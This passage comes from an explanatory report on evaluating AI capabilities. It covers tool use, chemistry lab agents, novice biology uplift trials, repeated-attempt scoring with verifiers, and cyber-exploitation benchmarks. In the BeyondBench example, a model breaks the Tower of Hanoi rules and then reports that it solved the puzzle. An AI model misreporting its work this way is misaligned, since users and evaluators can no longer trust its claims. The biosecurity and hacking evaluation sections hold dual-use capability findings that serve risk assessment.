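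Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early to avoid a very long answer. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full solution for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit, but one for eight disks needs only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models still cut their answers short. In response, the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had merely stopped early would have left an incomplete list of legal moves.

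These errors do not fit a constant error rate either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 moves with 12. The calculation in the table shows that an accurate model can fail because of length alone, but these models also became less reliable on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi still collapses sharply once the solution is long enough.

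Lawsen then asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of giving the solution themselves. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. The test is also weakened by the possibility that a model could reproduce such a program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues allowed no tools because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data. They compare a model that uses an interpreter to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

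Banning tools makes sense if the aim is to find out what the network can do alone. But Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. This rule-out inference uses failure at a sub-skill (carrying out steps) to cast doubt on a harder capability (programming). Lawsen's test is a counterexample for one famous program, and it would be stronger if the models had written programs for puzzles with no published solution.

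Someone who only needs the moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle can get them by running a program. Interpreters are free and widely available, the same program works for other numbers of disks, and a person who can't program can ask the model to write and run it. An evaluator who bans tools is testing the model's unaided calculation, which no user would have to rely on, so a failure doesn't show that the model couldn't help with a long calculation.

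### Scores with and without code

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compared Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a version they had trained to use Python. They tested both on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was correct. The Python version solved 15.4% of the 512 problems that the text-only model missed, and missed 1.8% that the text-only model solved, for a net gain of 13.6 percentage points, or about 70 problems. Some of this gain may come from the training rather than from access to Python, because the text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B.

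Python also helped with problems that call for little calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem could be solved with a standard algorithm. Python helped most on the problems with the highest ratings, but it still added about nine points on those with the lowest. In one case, the model used code as a person might. It guessed a value from a simple example, tested the guess on other examples with code, and then turned to an algebraic proof.

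Stronger models may gain less from running code. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on pencil-and-paper logic puzzles, either in a single answer or as agents that can check and correct their work. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles directly and 33.3% as an agent, a difference of four puzzles. Models without strong reasoning gained up to 30 percentage points. The agents benefited from repeated checking as well as any programs they ran, so these figures do not isolate the effect of code.

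### Storing facts and looking them up

Tools can also save a model from storing information in its weights. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's number of parameters limits how many facts it can memorise, but that a model of fixed size can retrieve an unlimited number with a suitable tool.

The proof depends on a simplified picture of knowledge, which Odonnat (2026) sets out in a talk with the same title. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and a country. The model must give the right value for every name and attribute, and the same type of model must be able to do this for every possible dataset in a given family. If the facts are independent, the model can't infer one from the others.

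A model with a fixed number of parameters can memorize only a limited number of facts. Suppose each person could have been born in any of 1,024 towns. Recording one birthplace takes ten bits, so a million birthplaces take ten million bits. A model that stores 16 bits in each parameter would need at least 625,000 parameters to hold them, and twice as many for two million people. With a database, the model only has to copy the name and attribute into a query and copy the result into its answer. If the database is correct, the model needs no extra parameters as the number of people grows.

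In experiments with small models that had no tool, the model size needed to recall 95% of the facts rose in proportion to the number of facts. With a tool, the required size levelled off. Models with a tool memorised facts at first, but once there were enough facts, they learned to write queries instead. These queries also worked on databases the models had not seen in training.

The limit is weaker when facts are related. Odonnat reports that models needed fewer parameters for correlated facts. Arithmetic is an extreme case because one method generates every answer. Kang and colleagues calculate that a model has to memorise a huge amount to check equations of the form a + b = c without a tool, and nothing if it has a tool. But a model that had learned column addition would not need to memorise the equations either. The partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found fall somewhere between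 memorising equations and learning a general method.

A model also needs somewhere to store intermediate results. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) proves that a simple machine that reads its input in order and has no tool needs at least 2ⁿ internal states to check whether two n-bit strings are equal. It has to remember which of the 2ⁿ possible first strings it read, which takes more than a million states for 20-bit strings. The paper also proves that one fixed machine can compare strings of any length if it can write on an external tape.

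Lin and Xu similarly argue that, for any token limit, some problems are too long to work through in words but can be solved with a short program. They count the program's output if the model has to read it, so code saves the most tokens when the answer is short. Reading back every move for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 328,000 tokens, as many as writing them out. In practice, the program can save the moves to a file instead.

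### What the interpreter does not supply

The model still has to turn the question into the right program. One example in *PAL* lists furniture, fridges and vegetables and asks for the number of vegetables. The model has to pick out the potatoes, cauliflower, lettuce, cabbage and onions, and the interpreter adds them up to get seven. If the model included the three fridges, the interpreter would return ten without reporting an error. Codex failed 28% of the original school problems even though Python did all the arithmetic.

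Choosing a formal description can be the hardest part of a problem. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model first reduced a geometry question to an equation, which the interpreter could not have found, and then wrote a program to search for whole numbers that satisfied it. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that code helped very little with geometry compared with three other types of problem.

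The model must also notice when a program's output is wrong. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* reports that programs that run but contain a logical error can lower a model's performance. Programs that crash do less harm and sometimes help, because the error message prompts the model to revise its work. Even a correct output may need interpretation. In an example from *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, a program calculates that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11:00. The model must convert this to 13:03, not 13:05.

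Without an outside check, a model may not detect an obvious mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how a small model, Qwen3-4B, broke the rules of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi at move 23 by putting disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued for another 40 moves and then reported that every disk had reached the final peg, although a correct solution takes at least 127 moves. A short program that checked each move against the rules would have caught the error, but only if someone had thought to write one.

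Some problems have no known short program, and others have one that takes too long to run. A five-line program can in principle solve the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks, but at a billion moves a second it would need about 585 years to finish. A program also can't supply measurements that nobody has made, so finding out how a new molecule behaves may require specialist software or a laboratory.

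## Chemistry and laboratory tools that carry the expertise

In 2023 two research groups connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to chemistry software and laboratory equipment. In both systems, the model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it has an answer or has finished the experiment.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these systems, Coscientist. Its planner, GPT-4, has four commands, which let it search the web, run Python code, consult an equipment manual, and start an experiment. The researchers tried it on six kinds of task, from planning how to make known compounds to controlling several instruments at once.

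In the most complete demonstration, researchers asked Coscientist to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up the reactions online, chose suitable ingredients from those available, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a robot that dispenses liquids. The program failed because it used the wrong command name for a heating and shaking device released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the manual, corrected the program and ran it again. Chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions. People moved the plates between machines by hand but made none of the decisions.

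Coscientist did less well when something went wrong outside the code. It wrote a working program to analyse a caffeine sample at a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. In another task, Coscientist had to use light absorption measurements to work out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It succeeded only after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light.

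*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the other system, ChemCrow, which has 18 tools. Some look up a molecule's price, patents or hazards. Others predict the product of a reaction or plan the reactions needed to make a given molecule, and one sends the plan to a robotic laboratory run by IBM. When the researchers asked for an insect repellent, ChemCrow chose DEET, planned its synthesis and had the robot make it. It made three known catalysts in the same way. The robot's software sometimes rejected a procedure, for instance because it used too little solvent. A chemist would normally fix such errors, but ChemCrow read the error message and adjusted the procedure until the software accepted it.

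Bran and colleagues point out that someone with access to the same tools could probably have gotten the same result by using them one at a time. The tools already contained most of the chemistry. GPT-4 chose which tool to use, supplied the input, and connected each tool's output to the next tool.

### How chemists and a model graded ChemCrow

Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, and asked four expert chemists to compare the answers. The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on harder tasks, because its chemistry was more accurate and it completed more of the work. They rated the quality of reasoning about the same, as expected, since both systems reason with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone did better on a few easy tasks, such as describing how to make paracetamol, which it could answer largely from memory.

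The researchers also had a language model grade the answers in the role of a teacher. It preferred plain GPT-4, whose answers were more fluent and looked more complete, although they often contained false statements. An evaluator who relied on this grader would have concluded that the tools made GPT-4 worse at chemistry. Bran and colleagues suggest that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade it. However, their own comparison favors the tools, because they helped choose the tasks and designed many of them to need tools.

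### When the tool supplies the skill

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison. They built an improved version of ChemCrow with 29 tools and tested the same models with and without it on 14 kinds of specialised task and three sets of exam questions. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from a code for its structure | 0% | 70% |
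| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% | 78% |
| Work out which ingredients would make a molecule | 0% | 42% |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| College calculation questions | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5% | 33.8% |

In the first three rows, a tool supplied a skill that the model almost entirely lacked. To predict a reaction, GPT-4o only had to pass the ingredients to a neural network trained for that purpose and report its output. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o alone would have correctly found that it could not predict reactions, but should not have concluded the same about a system built on it. The person using the system also needs less skill, an effect known as deskilling.

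However, a model that relies on tools for expertise is limited by their accuracy. A chemist examined 102 wrong answers to the specialised questions and attributed more than 99% of them to the tools, mostly because the prediction networks were inaccurate. On the exam questions, more than 90% of the errors were in the model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracted the model from the question. With tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored lower on two of the three exam sets, but it gained about five points on the calculation questions.

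Even a general web search can supply chemistry knowledge that a model lacks. Boiko and colleagues asked several systems how to make seven common compounds and scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. GPT-4 with web search got full marks for aspirin and paracetamol in every trial, and it was the only system to pass on ibuprofen. On two simpler compounds, it scored lower than some models without search.

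### When the tool fails without expertise

Rosetta is a collection of programs that scientists use to design proteins. Given a target shape, it searches for a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape. Using it well requires knowledge of biophysics and an unusual scripting language. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found that models knew general facts about Rosetta but often wrote scripts that did the wrong thing. In one case, a model correctly decided to discourage designs with more than five prolines, one type of amino acid, but then wrote a rule that rewarded those designs. Models often failed to notice this kind of mistake.

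The researchers asked several models to write nine common rules of this sort, ten times each. GPT-5 did best, with about 70% correct. The researchers then devised a simpler format and wrote a short program to translate it into Rosetta's language. With this format, all the models, including small ones, got at least 98.88% right.

With this format and a set of ready-made templates, the agent could do useful design work. Teneggi and colleagues gave it eight protein shapes and used prediction software to check how closely its designs would fold into them. On average, its results were within 0.2 ångströms (a fraction of an atom's width) of those from two specialised AI models for protein design. Those models cost almost nothing to run, so the agent had no advantage on this task. It was more useful for placing a rare amino acid inside a protein, which the specialised models can't do. On that task,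 the agent with GPT-5 did better than a script representing a human expert's first few days of work. An expert would normally refine such a script, and the researchers checked the designs only by simulation, so this result doesn't show that the agent can replace an expert.

The models still needed expertise to use Rosetta, but experts supplied it in advance by building the interface. They had to do this only once, and anyone with a copy can now benefit. A test of whether a model can write Rosetta scripts unaided would therefore go out of date as soon as somebody shared such an interface, even if the model never improved.

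In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tools without a custom interface of this kind. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but they did worse when they had to work out which tool a described project needed. In one harmless case study, agents used a protein-design model called ESM3 to redesign green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They could do it, but most did not succeed every time. Failures in the case studies often came from mishandling data or making mistakes in working without supervision. More biological detail in the prompt generally helped with the fluorescent protein, but not on every task, so even an expert might not know what to tell the agent.

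### When the difficulty moves to another step

Laboratory robots can take over much of the physical work. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents connected to robots that ran repeated cycles of designing and testing molecules. The agents found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets.

Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI systems have produced several findings that laboratories later confirmed, but that the evidence for a full cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back is often anecdotal. A computer can check many mathematical results almost immediately, whereas a biological experiment is slow and expensive and may give only a partial answer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT similarly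 conclude that researchers use AI a great deal, but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Choosing the right experiment to run next matters a lot when each one is expensive. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this skill with 20 decisions taken from the records of real laboratories. For each decision, an agent received the records available at the time and had to commit to a next step, which was graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%.

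The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They did better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the knowledge but did not apply it. A scientist who can give such a hint will therefore get more from these agents than a novice will. The scores may be somewhat too low, because a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only sensible one and each agent had only one try at each task.

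Agents also have to handle messier evidence than most tests contain. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. It argues that older tests, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists see every day.

### The tacit-knowledge argument

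Many people think a model can give only limited help to someone who has no robot and must do experiments by hand, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills, including the muscle memory and sense memory needed for delicate procedures, come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. If nobody can write a skill down, it won't be in a model's training text and the model can't teach it in a written answer, so a novice with an excellent model would still fail at the bench.

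The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) relied on sight, touch and even smell to judge problems in the laboratory. One said AI could help plan small parts of an experiment but not the whole thing, because planning the whole thing requires detailed knowledge of how work moves between stations in a particular laboratory.

In this rule-out inference, the missing sub-skill is the person's, not the model's. Its first premise could be wrong if a task needs less practice than experts think, and its second if a novice can pick up the skill without a mentor. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already made some knowledge less tacit. For example, a video can show a hand movement that would be very hard to describe.

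The best test of the argument is a trial with novices in a real laboratory, because computer-based tests leave out the manual work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). METR notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Neither result shows whether a novice could carry out the advice in a laboratory.

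### Trials of novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common exercise that takes about three days. The researchers randomly gave five of them OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five the internet alone.

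Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do alone. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. For the group without it, the paper reports one additional success, which would make two, but gives the total as three.

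In the pilot's early trials, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to o1, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus commonly used to carry genes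 in research, and measure RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved this. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the result is consistent with models hindering people, making no difference or doubling their chances. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

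Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis.

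The trial gives mixed support to the tacit-knowledge argument. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted 12% success at the central tasks without models and 27% with them, so the work as a whole proved harder than expected. But cell culture proved easier than the researchers expected. It depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people can learn some hands-on skills by watching.

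### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The low success rate in the trial could mean that the novices lacked manual skill or that the models gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to look for the cause. It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method of joining them before starting the laboratory work. Both choices depend on reading sequences, which a person can do entirely on a computer.

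Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and 12 eventually succeeded. By their last attempt, only 33 people were using the right pieces of DNA, and only 29 of those were also using a workable method. The success rate was therefore 20% among everyone who requested materials but 41% among those with a workable plan. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, which made it seem that nearly all the failures happened at the bench, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

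If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, 17 of the 29 with a workable plan failed, so practical difficulties still mattered.

The two explanations imply different things about newer models. A lack of practical skill might remain an obstacle however good a model's written advice becomes, but a better model can correct a wrong choice of DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit, although better advice in a transcript doesn't show that novices would succeed with it.

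The trial did not measure how much a model would help a novice obtain equipment and materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. A novice working alone would have to do all of these, but Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks.

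## Many attempts filtered by a checker

Someone who doesn't know the combination of a four-digit bicycle lock can try all 10,000 possibilities, and they will know which one is right because the lock will open. Models can solve hard problems in a similar way, by making many attempts and using a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, to pick out one that works. A model may complete the task this way even if almost all of its attempts fail.

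### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The model fails once with probability 0.99, and k times in a row with probability 0.99ᵏ. Its chance of at least one success, called coverage or pass@k, is therefore 1 − 0.99ᵏ. For any success rate p, the formula is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would usually see only failures.

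*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on benchmarks including SWE-bench Lite, another selection of problems from SWE-bench. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. But the researchers counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A programmer with a new bug often has no such tests, and would not know which of the 250 fixes to keep.

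With more attempts, the share of a test's problems that a model solves at least once usually grows much more slowly than it would if every problem were equally hard for the model. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If it had had a 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. Its successes came from a few problems, and its chance on most of the others was close to zero.

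Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this explanation with 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed the formula, but the average rose slowly because a small share of the problems had extremely low success rates. An evaluator can make a modest number of attempts at each problem and use the spread of success rates to forecast the results of many more attempts. On artificial data, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing power than the usual one.

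To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make more than k attempts at each problem. If C of N attempts are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − C failures) ÷ (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts at a problem is correct. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling more than five attempts and calculating the share of all possible sets of five that contain a correct one. They then average this share over the problems. For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the measured success rate of 20% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently gives estimates that are too low. Pass@5 rises steeply with p at first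 and then flattens, so measuring p slightly too low reduces the estimate more than measuring it slightly too high increases it.

### Checking one step at a time

If each dial of the bicycle lock clicked when it reached the right digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Similarly, being able to check part of a task can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs.

Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes all five in a row about once in 100,000 tries. But if a verifier can check each step, and the model can retry from the last correct one, it needs ten attempts per step on average, or 50 in total. With 100 attempts in total, it would finish about 98% of the time.

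An evaluator who required a score of 50% on each step would conclude that the model lacked all five sub-skills. If a sub-skill means getting the step right on the first try, retrying bypasses it, but the model can finish the task however the evaluator defines the sub-skill.

The calculation assumes that the model can save its progress, that a failed step does no lasting damage, and that a verifier can recognise a good step. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can confirm that each line is valid, but a valid line may not help complete the proof, so a program searching for a proof may have to go back several lines. Many attempts can help a weak model even without saving partial proofs. Brown and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at each of 130 problems in Lean, and it proved more of them than GPT-4o did with one attempt at each.

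Evolutionary program search uses a score instead of a yes-or-no check. A model writes variations on a program, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones become the starting points for the next round. The model only has to make an occasional improvement that the scorer can detect, rather than write the final program from scratch.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Suppose a model is right in 0.1% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the model produces 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. Making more attempts doesn't change that percentage, because right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. With the same verifier, if the model were right in 10% of its attempts, about 92% of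 the accepted answers would be correct.

A verifier that rejects some right answers does less harm than one that accepts wrong answers, since the model can usually make more attempts. A second check can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the second check also accepted 1% of wrong answers, only about ten of the 999 wrong answers would remain, and 91% of the accepted answers would be correct.

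Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed. The passing programs from weaker models were more often faulty, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Much of the gap came from exercises with particularly poor tests, so better tests would have narrowed it.

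The researchers also gave a model one point for each correct program and deducted up to eight for each faulty one that passed the checker. Even though attempts carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the deduction for a faulty program was more than one point, the best number could be zero.

When a task has no automatic verifier, a system can choose the most common answer or ask another model to score the answers, but neither method is good at finding a rare correct one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98.44% of a set of mathematics problems correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts. The best selection method that Brown and colleagues tried picked the right answer for only 41.41% of the problems, compared with 40.50% when it had 100 attempts to choose from.

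### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. In some of them, the model has to find an input that exploits a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets too much input spill into neighbouring memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored an average of 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or cyber defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In their own system, Project Naptime, the model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system checked the result automatically.

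| GPT-4 Turbo's average score | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, rerun by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Retrying alone achieved little. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the score to 0.20, and every success earned only partial credit. Most of the improvement came from letting the model reason, use tools and see the results of its actions. Further attempts then closed the remaining gap.

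*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites this result to argue that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. It describes the scores as the share of flaws that GPT-4 Turbo exploited, but they are averages that include partial credit. The result is strong evidence that Meta's test missed most of what the model could do, but weaker evidence that no test could establish a useful limit, because Meta's researchers had not tried tools or reasoning.

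Project Naptime also benefited from a shortcut that existed only in the tests. In a second group of tests, where the model had to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs could be crashed in a much easier way than the test's designers had intended. After they removed this shortcut, the score fell to 0.55.

They also warned that real security research is harder, because much of it is finding the right place to look. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach by typing input. But later that year Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The method therefore worked outside the test, at least for a team of experts.

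### Bigger budgets in hacking tests

In newer tests, an agent can make many small attempts within one long run. When it sees one approach fail, it tries another, until it succeeds or uses up its budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

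In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The longest tasks need the most tokens. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

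Success rates can hide how affordable an attack is, so Irregular recommends reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average. The model would fail a test with a 50% pass mark, but many attackers could afford $200.

Larger budgets don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantially larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, the set of challenges from hacking competitions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped improving on Cybench within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after 800. For the strongest models, a larger budget may make a visible difference only on tasks harder than those in existing tests. AISI found that Claude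 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its test suites with only 2.5 million tokens.

The agents in AISI's tests got feedback on whether they had succeeded. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. But it can exaggerate a model's ability in other subjects, because a scientist with an unanswered question, for example, has nobody to mark each guess. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and counted any correct submission. This raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when they were not.

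McFadyen and colleagues also used five tests outside hacking to compare one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on 12 research-level mathematics problems. The newest models generally gained less from separate attempts, and three of them did slightly worse on the mathematics problems. An evaluator who tries only one arrangement may miss successes that the other would reveal.

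### Whether retrying reveals an ability or replaces one

A thief can open a combination lock without understanding locks by trying every combination. A model's rare success could similarly be a lucky guess, or it could come from an ability the model uses unreliably.

One way to tell whether correct answers came from sound reasoning is to read the successful attempts. Brown and colleagues checked 15 correct answers to school mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved less than 10% of the time. The reasoning was sound in 11 of them, and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. Retrying does not produce every ability. Eight models from the Pythia family, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the programming-contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

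A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes rare successes common. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a verifier marks the answers, and the successful kinds of attempt become more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original versions overtook them when both had many. On one set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helped models find solutions they could already reach, but made some other solutions harder to find.

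*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a right final answer can come from bad reasoning. This matters most when a model gets many attempts, because it has more chances to guess. The paper proposes counting an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. However, Yue and colleagues had checked some of the rare successes by hand and found valid reasoning behind most of them.

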